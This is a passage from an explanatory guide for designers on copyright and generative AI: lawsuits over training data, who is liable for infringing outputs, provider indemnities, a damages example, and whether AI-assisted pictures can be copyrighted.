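At one of the October hearings, Lee suggested that "mash-up" lyrics made by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing that month, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She did not appear to have ruled on fair use by early December. In November, a California judge dismissed the publishers' claims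 against Anthropic over more than 20,000 other songs but allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

A win for Anthropic would help image developers defend the purpose of training. It would help them less with outputs, because a picture that mixes several comic-book heroes may still show each one clearly, while a text that uses a few scattered words from several songs may not copy any of them.

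### The artists' own case

Three American artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed *Andersen v. Stability AI* in January 2023, and others have since joined them. They are suing Stability AI and Midjourney, along with Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion, and DeviantArt, an online gallery that offered its members a generator based on that model.

The artists claim that the companies copied their pictures for training, that the trained model contains compressed copies of them, and that anyone who distributes the model therefore distributes copies too. Their complaint quotes Stability's former chief executive, who said the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them.

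Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint in October 2023 and let the artists rewrite it. In August 2024 he allowed their claims of direct copyright infringement to go forward, along with a claim that Stability had induced users to infringe. He dismissed claims that the companies had removed copyright information and been unjustly enriched, and that DeviantArt had broken its own terms. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so Orrick found it plausible that the model contains protected works but has not decided whether it does.

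The inducement claim may be harder to prove now that the Supreme Court has narrowed contributory liability in *Cox v. Sony*. The artists will probably rely on the former chief executive's remark and on how the developers built and promoted their generators. The Lanham Act claims against Midjourney, about names and distinctive looks, are also still pending.

On 28 September 2026 Orrick postponed the next major hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He will then consider whether the artists may sue on behalf of a class and whether either side should win without a trial. Fair use is likely to be the main issue. He has set no trial date but does not expect to allow further delays. An appeal could easily add a year or more, so designers are unlikely to get a final answer about image generators before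 about 2029.

The car photography company Evox Productions sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt in California in 2026, alleging that they trained on at least 100,000 of its pictures, as Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports. Evox's position is more like Thomson Reuters's than most illustrators' positions are, because it owns a large, specialised collection and a car dealer might well generate a picture instead of licensing one.

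### Is the generator itself a copy?

Who infringes after training ends depends on whether the model contains copies. If the weights are only a set of learned numbers, the developer's copying ended when it deleted the training files. If they contain a photograph, everyone who downloads the model may be copying it again.

In London, Getty dropped its claim about Stability AI's training during the trial because it had no evidence that the model had been trained in the UK. Its remaining claim was for secondary infringement, on the basis that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country in the form of Stable Diffusion. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be an infringing copy even if it is intangible, as *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) explains, so a downloaded model could in principle be one.

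The judge in *Getty Images v Stability AI* decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it does not store any of Getty's works and never has. English judges had earlier treated a memory chip as an infringing copy, but they did so for the brief time when it contained a pirated video game.

UK law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argues that the model meets this test because making it there would have meant copying millions of its photographs, whether or not the finished model contains them. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty did not argue at trial that the model's weights store its photographs.

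Smith gave permission to appeal because the question has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. There appeared to be no judgment by early December. The court will not decide whether training within the UK infringes copyright.

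On 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a different result in a case about text. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics were therefore present in the model, and that this was reproduction under EU law even though the model stores them only as numerical values. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the infringing outputs, because the users had typed only simple requests. The judgment was open to appeal.

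The two courts disagree less than it seems. Getty had not tried to show that particular photographs were stored in the weights, while GEMA had proved memorisation song by song. On the Munich court's reasoning, a version of Stable Diffusion that produces an almost exact copy of a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz when given her name contains a copy of that portrait, but not necessarily of the other two billion pictures. Most photographers could not show that a generator had memorised their work, so the German ruling would mainly help those whose pictures appear in many places on the web.

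### The EU's exception for data mining

The EU's text-and-data-mining exception, in Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, is the main legal basis for training in Europe. Developers must have lawful access to the works, and rightsholders can opt out. For works on the internet, the opt-out must be in a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one. Rightsholders cannot opt out of the separate exception for scientific research in Article 3.

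The directive predates modern image generators, and some scholars doubt that its drafters had them in mind. The EU's AI Act of 2024 supports applying the exception to AI training, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. The Munich court accepted that the exception can cover copies made to analyse works, but held that it does not cover lasting copies inside the finished model.

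The best-known case about pictures concerns LAION, whose dataset Stability used. The German photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures in the dataset. LAION had downloaded it from a stock agency's website to check with software whether it matched its caption. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloads, but the ban was written in ordinary English.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, since LAION is a non-profit that publishes its dataset for free. But it suggested that a prohibition in plain language might count as machine-readable, now that software can interpret sentences. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION. It thought the agency's wording was not an effective opt-out because Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret it when LAION downloaded the picture in 2021. The court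 allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Both decisions concern building a dataset, not training a generator. They also show how weak an opt-out can be for a visual artist. An illustrator can block crawlers on her own website, but not on the bookshops' pages that show her covers or the social media pages where fans post her drawings. Opting out today also does not affect a generator trained in 2022. Advocate General Szpunar has advised the Court of Justice not to rule on training in *Like Company v Google*, so an answer for the whole EU may be some years away.

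### What governments propose

The British government suggested a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, in December 2024. Musicians, artists and publishers objected strongly, and ministers have since withdrawn their support for it. British law currently allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company that trained a commercial generator in the UK on unlicensed pictures would probably infringe copyright. Developers can avoid this by training elsewhere, as Stability did.

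A California bill, AB 412, would require AI developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they trained on. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation calls the bill unworkable because the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works, and owners can register some works without depositing a copy that the public can see. He argues that small developers would struggle most. Identifying works would be difficult, particularly uncredited pictures, but without some disclosure, an illustrator may have to sue to find out whether a developer used her work.

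China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require developers to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. They do not specify whether training on an unlicensed picture infringes copyright.

### If a court rules against the developer

Suppose a packaging designer delivered a label with an AI-generated harbour scene to a brewery in 2025, and in 2028 an American court rules that the developer trained its generator unlawfully. The brewery will want to know whether it has to destroy its bottles.

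The ruling almost certainly does not affect the designer, as long as the harbour image copies nobody's picture. The developer made the training copies, so it would owe the damages. The ruling did not change the test for whether the label infringes, and US copyright law has no rule that makes everything a generator produces unlawful because of how it was trained. Nor would the designer be secondarily liable for the training, since paying for a subscription does not induce copying that the developer did years earlier.

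Even if the court finds that training is fair use, the label still infringes if its harbour turns out to be a near-copy of somebody's photograph. A ruling on training might make such a claim easier to bring, because lawsuits can force developers to reveal which pictures they used. Copyright claims in the United States have a three-year time limit, but each new print run can start a new period.

A studio that fine-tunes a model on an illustrator's drawings, rather than only prompting an existing one, makes training copies itself, so a ruling on training applies directly to it. If it then uses the model to win commissions the illustrator would otherwise have had, its position looks similar to Ross's, because it copied a competitor's work to build a substitute. It also cannot defend the copying by citing the many other uses that a general-purpose generator has.

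Running someone else's model on a studio's own computers is riskier than using a website, at least in Europe. If courts follow the Munich judges, downloading a model whose weights contain a memorised photograph would count as copying the photograph. If Getty wins its appeal, a London studio that keeps Stable Diffusion on its computers could be liable for possessing an infringing copy, and after a widely reported judgment it would struggle to claim it didn't know the copy was infringing. Designers who use a generator through a website do not possess the model.

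The more likely consequence for users is losing the tool. A US court can order a company to stop infringing and to destroy infringing copies, possibly including a model if the court thinks it contains them. Judges have discretion over these orders and may prefer damages when millions of people use a product. Chhabria dismissed the idea that rulings against developers would stop the technology, and expected companies to find a way to pay. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated books but not to withdraw Claude.

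A tool can also shut down before a court rules against it. Ross closed its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The trial judge did not reject its fair use defence until 2025. If a service closed, a designer would keep the pictures already downloaded but could lose saved prompts, custom styles and any fine-tuned model stored there. This matters most for work in series, since an illustrator who has generated twelve pages of a picture book might be unable to make the thirteenth match. Retraining a generator on other pictures could cause the same problem, much as Greg Rutkowski's name stopped working in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

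Damage to reputation is harder to predict because it does not depend on the legal result. A children's publisher may be embarrassed to have used a generator whose developer has just lost in court for copying illustrators' work, even if the publisher's own covers are lawful. Readers and artists may object just as strongly if the developer wins, since training can be fair use even when nobody asked or paid the artists. Designers can reduce this risk by choosing a generator trained on licensed pictures, although it can still produce a protected character.

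## Who pays if an output infringes?

Anyone who copies or publishes an infringing image can be liable for it, including the company that runs the generator, the designer, the agency and the client. The copyright owner chooses whom to sue, and the contracts between the potential defendants then determine who pays.

No court appears to have held a user liable for an infringing AI-generated picture. US courts had not ruled on the question by March 2026, according to National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026). In April, DLA Piper knew of no such ruling in the UK, the EU or China. Courts in China and Germany have instead held providers liable, and the film studios want a US court to hold Midjourney liable too.

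### Who makes the copy?

In the United States, a person or company directly infringes copyright only if their own conduct causes the copying. Courts call this requirement volitional conduct, and it matters most when a machine copies something automatically. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a critic of the Church of Scientology posted its founder's writings to an online discussion group, and the computers of Netcom, an internet provider, automatically stored the posts. A California court held that Netcom was not a direct infringer, because direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation".

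In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company planned to record television programmes on its own servers at customers' request. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customers would be making the copies. It thought volition came from "the person who actually presses the button", not from the machine's owner.

By this reasoning, a designer who types a prompt and clicks "generate" makes the copy, and the provider only supplies the equipment. Anthropic has made this argument about song lyrics, and Midjourney makes it about film characters.

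But the comparison with a recorder also helps the designer, because people choose which programme to record. A designer who asks for a woman on a rooftop at dusk has not chosen the memorised photograph that the generator reproduces. The U.S. Copyright Office compares users of generators to people who hire an artist and give general instructions. National Law Review reasons that if users have too little control to own a generated picture, they may also have too little control to count as its copier. This argument is much weaker when the user asks for a character by name, such as Darth Vader.

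If the designer didn't make the copy, the provider probably did. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a case about property photographs, the Ninth Circuit said that a website operator could infringe directly by selecting material or by controlling the copying beyond running its site generally. An AI developer selects the training data, though it collects billions of pictures without looking at most of them. Justice Scalia's dissent in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014) similarly contrasted a copy shop with a video-on-demand service, which chooses the films it offers. A court could also hold both the provider and the designer directly liable, since the rule doesn't limit a copy to one maker.

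A person who generates a picture and deletes it has a good argument that they did not engage in volitional conduct. That argument is weaker for professional work, because downloading the picture, editing it, sending it to a client and printing it are all deliberate acts of copying or distribution, whatever happened inside the generator. A brewery that prints the picture on 50,000 labels has almost no argument about volition. Ignorance of the original doesn't help either. Hearst was held liable in 1944 for printing a story it didn't know was copied.

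This puts everyone in the chain at risk:

- **The designer** copies the image by downloading, editing and delivering it.
- **The agency** copies it into layouts, and may also be vicariously liable if it supervised the designer and profited from the work.
- **The client** copies and distributes it in a campaign or on a product.
- **The publisher or printer** makes and distributes the finished copies.

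When several parties took part in the same infringement, an American court can make each one liable for the full award. The copyright owner can then collect from whichever of them can pay, which will rarely be a freelancer. Websites that only host users' uploads have a safe harbour under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) if they remove infringing material after receiving notice and meet the law's other conditions.

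### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025. It was the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*). Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in September, and the court later combined the cases.

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) sets Midjourney's pictures beside images of the studios' own characters. Many of the prompts name a character or film. "Buzz Lightyear flying, animated" produced Buzz Lightyear, and "Guardians of the Galaxy, 2023, 4K" produced three of that film's heroes. Among the much vaguer prompts, "Pixar" produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.*, and "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man.

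The studios call Midjourney a "virtual vending machine" and claim that it infringed directly, by copying their works for training and by reproducing and distributing their characters in outputs. They also claim that it is secondarily liable for its users' infringements. Part of their evidence is the Explore page, a searchable gallery where Midjourney displays users' pictures with the prompts that made them. Searching it for "Yoda" or "Shrek" therefore shows users how to generate the character.

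Before suing, the studios asked Midjourney to reject prompts for their characters or to screen the finished pictures, but neither studio received a substantive reply. Midjourney already blocked nudity and some violence, so the studios argue that it could easily have done either.

Midjourney (2025) answered the complaint in August, arguing that training on billions of public images is fair use and relying on the two California rulings about books. It described its service as an instrument that makes pictures only at users' direction, and pointed out that its terms forbid infringement. It said it cannot know whether a picture infringes until an owner identifies it and explains how somebody is using it, because people have lawful reasons to draw famous characters, such as fan art or social commentary. In its view, the studios should have sent takedown notices for specific images.

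Midjourney also accused the studios of unclean hands, a defence against claimants who have behaved improperly. It said that many dozens of its subscribers used the studios' corporate email addresses, and that visual effects companies working for the studios used the service.

Blaming users is more convincing when a subscriber typed "Darth Vader" than when someone typed "Superhero fight scene", without naming a hero, and Midjourney's model produced Spider-Man. The argument about lawful uses also has a weakness, because Midjourney sells subscriptions and would be relying on its customers' purposes. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected a commercial copy shop's similar argument that its course packs were fair use because students used them for study.

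In Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), lawyers disagreed about Disney's case against Midjourney. Randall McCarthy argued that an output may be only an intermediate step, since users can change it before publishing. Robert Rosenberg replied that Midjourney, unlike YouTube, creates the pictures it delivers, so the safe harbour for websites that host other people's uploads should not protect it. Rosenberg's argument seems stronger for the pictures Midjourney generates, but the safe harbour is more likely to cover what users choose to display on the Explore page.

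On 15 June 2026 the magistrate judge ruled on what the studios must disclose about their own use of AI. Tushnet, in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, explains that Midjourney wanted to show that the studios were developing the same technology, which would suggest that the technology was transformative. The judge rejected this argument because fair use depends on what the defendant did with the works. He also thought that the studios' conduct could support an unclean hands defence only if it was serious, directly related to the case and harmful to Midjourney.

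The studios have to hand over documents about AI tools that make pictures of the disputed characters for consumers, including the data used to train those tools. These documents could show what market exists for licensed AI images. The studios can withhold documents about tools that consumers will never use.

Midjourney also asked for every prompt that the studios' lawyers had tried, including those that didn't produce a picture for the complaint. The judge refused because American law protects lawyers' preparation for a lawsuit. Tushnet objects that the ruling makes it harder to find out how much effort it took to produce an infringing picture. If the lawyers needed 500 attempts to get Spider-Man from a vague prompt, the example would be weak evidence about ordinary use, whereas needing only two would be a serious warning to designers.

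The judge thought the unused prompts mattered little compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts connected with the studios' works. The two sides were working out how to sample the subscriber prompts. Midjourney's terms make prompts and pictures public by default, so designers should assume that a copyright owner could one day read their prompts.

*Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reported in July that Midjourney was still pressing the studios to reveal their internal use of AI. An order of 29 September 2026 requires Midjourney itself to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, according to *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (PayAuthors, 2026). Few outsiders have ever seen a commercial image generator's full training set, although the order gives access only to the studios'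 side.

By early December no court appeared to have decided whether Midjourney infringed.

### After *Cox v. Sony*

*Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, made the studios' secondary claim harder to prove, because they now have to show that Midjourney induced its users' infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All nine justices ruled for the internet provider Cox, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, did not accept the majority's rule. She would have kept other grounds for secondary liability, including material contribution, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). AIPLA, a lawyers' association, had argued for the same position.

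AI companies began to cite *Cox* within weeks. In April, Nanonoble, a Singapore company that Disney had also sued, asked a court to dismiss the contributory claim against it (Robertson, 2026, *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal*). News publishers suing OpenAI dropped their claim of material contribution. In August, a New York judge refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new theories in its place (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*).

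Midjourney filed its own motion in July, arguing that a service is not liable merely because some users use it to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. Midjourney answered that the studios had shown no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement. The motion was still pending in October, and there appeared to be no ruling by early December.

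An earlier decision about the chipmaker NVIDIA may help the studios. Authors claimed that NVIDIA's software for building language models included scripts whose only purpose was to fetch and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. The court let their contributory infringement claim go forward on two theories, that NVIDIA induced infringement and that it provided a service tailored to infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), the court held that advertising is only one example of inducement, so the authors did not have to allege that NVIDIA advertised infringing uses. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* cautions that the ruling concerns what the authors alleged, not what they have proved.

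Unlike those scripts, Midjourney's model can draw lighthouses as well as Minions, so "tailored to infringement" is a difficult argument. The studios will probably do better arguing inducement, with the Explore page as evidence. The Supreme Court held the file-sharing company Grokster liable for inducement in 2005 because it had promoted its software for copying films and music. The studios could have a stronger inducement case against MiniMax, a Chinese company they sued in September 2025, because it advertised its video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket".

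*Cox* does not affect direct or vicarious liability. Midjourney admits that it has the right and ability to moderate prompts, which should help the studios' vicarious claim.

Secondary liability depends on someone else's direct infringement, so to win this part of the case the studios have to show that Midjourney's subscribers infringed, even though they have not sued any of them. A win on this point could give copyright owners a useful precedent against users. If Midjourney wins because its users made the copies, owners would have a reason to sue the users directly. Designers would benefit most from a ruling that Midjourney itself made the copies, although they could still be liable for publishing them.

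### The Ultraman cases

Chinese courts have held providers liable for images that users prompted. The company that licenses the Japanese television hero Ultraman in China sued the operators of two AI services there.

In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website sold an AI drawing service to its members. Users who asked for Ultraman received pictures identical or very similar to the character. The website's filters blocked only some prompts. The court held that the company had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt Ultraman and had broken China's 2023 rules on generative AI services, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The company had bought access to somebody else's model, so a business, such as a design studio that offers customers a generator on its website, can be liable for outputs even if it didn't train the model.

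The Hangzhou case concerned a platform where users could upload pictures of Ultraman, fine-tune a model on them and share the result. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for helping users infringe and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan. An appeal court upheld the ruling in December 2024. The users who had uploaded the pictures were not sued, presumably because the platform was easier to find and better able to pay.

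The Guangzhou court treated the provider as the copier, as the Munich court did with OpenAI over German song lyrics. An American court that followed *Cartoon Network* closely might have treated the users as the copiers. But DLA Piper thinks that users who intentionally create infringing pictures could also be liable in the UK, the EU and China, particularly if they helped to train the model. Users who distribute such pictures could be liable too.

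### What the providers promise

A contract can't stop a copyright owner from suing a designer or client, but it can make someone else pay. Providers began to offer indemnities in 2023 to reassure large companies. The table summarizes the terms and public commitments they issued between 2023 and early 2026. Providers often revise these terms, and large customers may negotiate their own.

| Provider | Protection for the customer | Main limits |
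|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | Indemnity for enterprise customers whose plan includes it | Only eligible features that use Adobe's own models, not other companies' models in the same app |
| Getty Images | Indemnity for its own generator, which Getty described as uncapped | Its cheaper iStock generator launched with $10,000 of legal cover |
| OpenAI | Indemnity for ChatGPT Enterprise and for developers who pay for its models | None for individual subscribers; businesses that use ChatGPT under the general terms indemnify OpenAI |
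| Google | Indemnity for outputs and training data, for customers of covered Google Cloud services | Excludes outputs that the customer should have known were likely to infringe |
| Microsoft | Pays judgments and settlements for commercial customers of Copilot and its cloud AI services | The customer must leave the filters on and must not try to infringe |
| Midjourney | None | A user whose deliberate infringement costs Midjourney money may have to repay it |

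Whether a customer is protected depends more on the customer's size than on the choice of AI company. OpenAI indemnifies a bank that uses its models under an enterprise contract, but not an illustrator with an ordinary subscription. The illustrator may even have to indemnify OpenAI. OpenAI's general terms, as National Law Review quotes them from March 2026, require any "business or organization" that uses ChatGPT to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims about that use or the outputs. This clause would apply to a freelancer who trades through a company. OpenAI's consumer terms have also capped its own liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater.

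An indemnity usually works like insurance. The customer tells the provider promptly about the lawsuit and lets the provider run the defence, and the provider pays any judgment or any settlement it has approved. A customer that apologises publicly and offers the claimant money before telling the provider may lose its protection.

The exclusions also remove many of the situations that worry designers most:

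- **Recognisable characters.** Google and OpenAI exclude outputs that the customer knew or should have known were likely to infringe. An agency that publishes a picture of Spider-Man can hardly claim that it didn't recognise him. The promise is most useful for obscure pictures that nobody at the agency could have identified.
- **The customer's own files.** Providers generally exclude claims that arise from reference images or fine-tuning material that the customer had no right to use.
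- **Edited pictures.** OpenAI's service terms have excluded outputs that the customer modified or combined with other material. Designers do this all the time, and an opponent could argue that a composite of three generated pictures and a stock photograph has no cover.
- **Filters.** Microsoft, Google and OpenAI withdraw protection from customers who switch off or get round the safety features.
- **Trade marks.** The same three exclude trade mark claims that arise from using an output in trade. This largely removes protection for generated logos and packaging.

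An indemnity also protects only the people it names. If an agency holds the enterprise account, its client is usually not the provider's customer and has to claim against the agency. The agency then has to check whether its indemnity covers money it owes under its contract with the client, or only claims that a copyright owner brings against it directly.

These indemnities are still valuable because defending an American copyright case can cost more than the damages, and because a provider that has promised to pay has a reason to improve its filters. But a large company could easily pay for a few disputes, and the exclusions let it avoid paying for the most likely ones. An indemnity is therefore weak evidence that a generator rarely copies.

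### What "commercially safe" means

Adobe and Getty market their generators as safe for commercial use, mainly because of the training data. When Adobe launched Firefly in 2023, it said it had trained the model on Adobe Stock pictures, openly licensed work and pictures whose copyright had expired. Getty trained its generator on its creative stock library and left out its news photographs, so the training data included few identifiable politicians and celebrities.

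A court is much less likely to find training unlawful if the data is licensed, so customers are less likely to lose the tool. However, if the model memorises a stock photograph, a licence to train on it doesn't automatically let users publish a near-copy. The stock agency's terms with its contributors would have to allow this too. Licensed training also doesn't reliably keep out protected characters.

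In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the images used to train Adobe's Firefly came from AI generators, including Midjourney. People had uploaded them to Adobe Stock, which accepts AI-generated work. Adobe replied that its moderators check every submission for trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names.

This weakens the claim that Firefly avoided its competitors' methods, because it learned partly and indirectly from models trained on unlicensed pictures. The share is small, at 5%, and does not make Firefly's outputs unlawful. The moderators could probably remove a generated Mickey Mouse, but they could not be expected to recognise a near-copy of an unknown photographer's picture.

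Adobe trained Firefly on its stock contributors' pictures under the general licence that they had accepted when they uploaded them, in many cases years before Firefly existed. Contributors could not opt their accepted pictures out of training, though Adobe began to pay them a bonus in September 2023. Some complained that they had never knowingly agreed to train a competitor and that Firefly's pictures were crowding theirs out of the same marketplace. Adobe's legal position looks stronger than that of a company that scraped the web, but an old general licence is a weak form of consent to training.

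The label "commercially safe" describes the provider's view of its own legal position, usually backed by a promise to some customers. It is a good reason to prefer one tool over another, but a designer still has to check each picture.

### A freelancer, a client and a photographer

Suppose a freelance designer earns $2,000 for a poster for an American drinks company. In her contract, she warrants that the work is original and promises to indemnify the company if it isn't. She uses an image generator, and the background turns out to be a near-copy of a photograph that its owner registered years ago. The owner sues the company, which published the poster and has more money than the designer.

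The photographer can choose statutory damages, which usually range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. A court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer neither knew nor had reason to know that it was infringing. The total rises with the number of photographs copied, not the number of posters. A campaign that infringed twelve registered photographs could cost between $9,000 and $1.8 million before any reduction for innocent infringement.

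Say the court awards $20,000 and orders the company to pay $60,000 towards the photographer's legal fees. The company's own lawyers cost $70,000, so it has lost $150,000 in all. The designer can afford to pay $15,000.

| Arrangement | Provider pays | Designer pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise from the designer or the provider | $0 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Designer indemnifies the company | $0 | $15,000 | $135,000 |
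| Designer indemnifies the company, and a provider's indemnity covers it up to $10,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| The company's own enterprise account has an uncapped indemnity that covers the poster | $150,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The same account, but the designer uploaded the photograph as a reference | $0 | $15,000 | $135,000 |

The designer's indemnity barely reduces the company's loss. She could lose her savings over a $2,000 job, and the company would still bear 90% of the cost. Insurance that covers infringement would be worth more to both of them, as long as it doesn't exclude AI-generated work.

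The first row also assumes that the company doesn't pursue the designer in some other way. It might claim that she also infringed and should share the damages, but without a contract it can't rely on recovering much.

Legal fees make up most of the bill, so even if the court awarded only $750, the total would be $130,750. Many such disputes therefore settle early for a modest sum. The photographer could also use the Copyright Claims Board, a federal small-claims tribunal that can award up to $30,000, but the company could refuse to take part.

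The designer's conduct could raise the award. If her prompt history shows that she typed the photographer's name or uploaded the picture, a court might find the infringement wilful. If the court then awarded the maximum of $150,000, the company would lose $280,000 in total. Neutral prompts such as "harbour at dawn" would help her, but they wouldn't remove her liability.

If the photographer had registered the picture too late for statutory damages and legal fees, they could usually claim their actual losses, such as the missing licence fee, plus any profits the company made from using the picture. For a single poster background this could come to a few thousand dollars, so few lawyers would take the case for a share of the winnings.

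British courts don't award statutory damages of this kind. They usually order the infringer to pay a reasonable licence fee or hand over profits, and the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs. The same poster might lead to a smaller award in London, but the company could still ask the designer to pay it.

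## Who owns an AI-assisted work?

In the United States, a person who makes a picture with an AI generator can own copyright in the parts they determined, and nobody owns copyright in the rest. The Copyright Office takes this to mean that a picture made only by prompting has no copyright owner. No court has ruled on that view yet, but a case is pending in Colorado. Chinese courts have protected some prompted pictures and refused to protect others, while British law has an old provision that might protect them all.

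### A machine cannot be the author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built a system called the Creativity Machine, which generated the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He applied to register the picture, naming the machine as its author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created it, and two courts upheld the refusal.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Patricia Millett of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained why the author must be human. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so she looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, which requires an ability to own property. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. These provisions make no sense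 for a machine, and the Act treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them. The Copyright Office had also required a human author since 1973, and Millett inferred that Congress adopted that reading when it passed the current Act in 1976.

The court did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author too. If it does not, Congress could change the rule.

*Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal. The lower court's ruling therefore stands, but the justices did not endorse it. The government had told them that the case raised no broader question about works people create using AI.

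Thaler lost largely because he insisted that the machine had worked alone. He later argued that he was the author because he had made and used it, but the court refused to consider this because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. A designer would name herself as the author from the start. For this reason, Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human authorship rule will have little practical effect. That seems too optimistic, because the court did not decide how much a user has to contribute to count as an author.

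### Why the Copyright Office thinks prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors. Courts may give this conclusion some weight but do not have to follow it.

The Office treats a prompt as a set of instructions that conveys ideas, not expression. It relies on older disputes between people who commissioned work and those who carried it out. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the software. In 1990 another appeals court reached the same conclusion about a home builder who had given a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan. A third court held in 1991 that a man who assembled some maps and directed a printer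 in detail to combine them could be an author, because the printer only had to transcribe what he had already worked out. The Office thinks generators do much more than transcribe, unlike the printer in that case.

To illustrate this, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also included a long list of photographic terms. The picture had the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The system supplied the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different picture.

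In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt many times does not make the user the author of the resulting image, because each attempt is another roll of the dice. The effort involved does not matter either, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that copyright rewards originality and not hard work. Choosing one picture from many also does not make someone its author. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared this to walking into a gallery with an elephant at sunset in mind and finding a painting that fits.

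The lawyer Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, thinks the conclusion about prompts is too broad. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a user should count as the author if the instructions are detailed enough for the picture to reflect the user's conception. Film studios warned against a permanent rule because prompts could become far more precise. The Office accepted that better tools might change its answer, but added that tools that automatically rewrite prompts could further reduce users' control.

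### Allen's 624 prompts

*Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, has become the main test of the US Copyright Office's position. Jason Allen made the image with Midjourney and says he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four pictures each time, and he chose one, asked for variations and chose again. He then retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

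The Office was willing to register Allen's own changes if he excluded the image Midjourney generated. He refused and sued in 2024.

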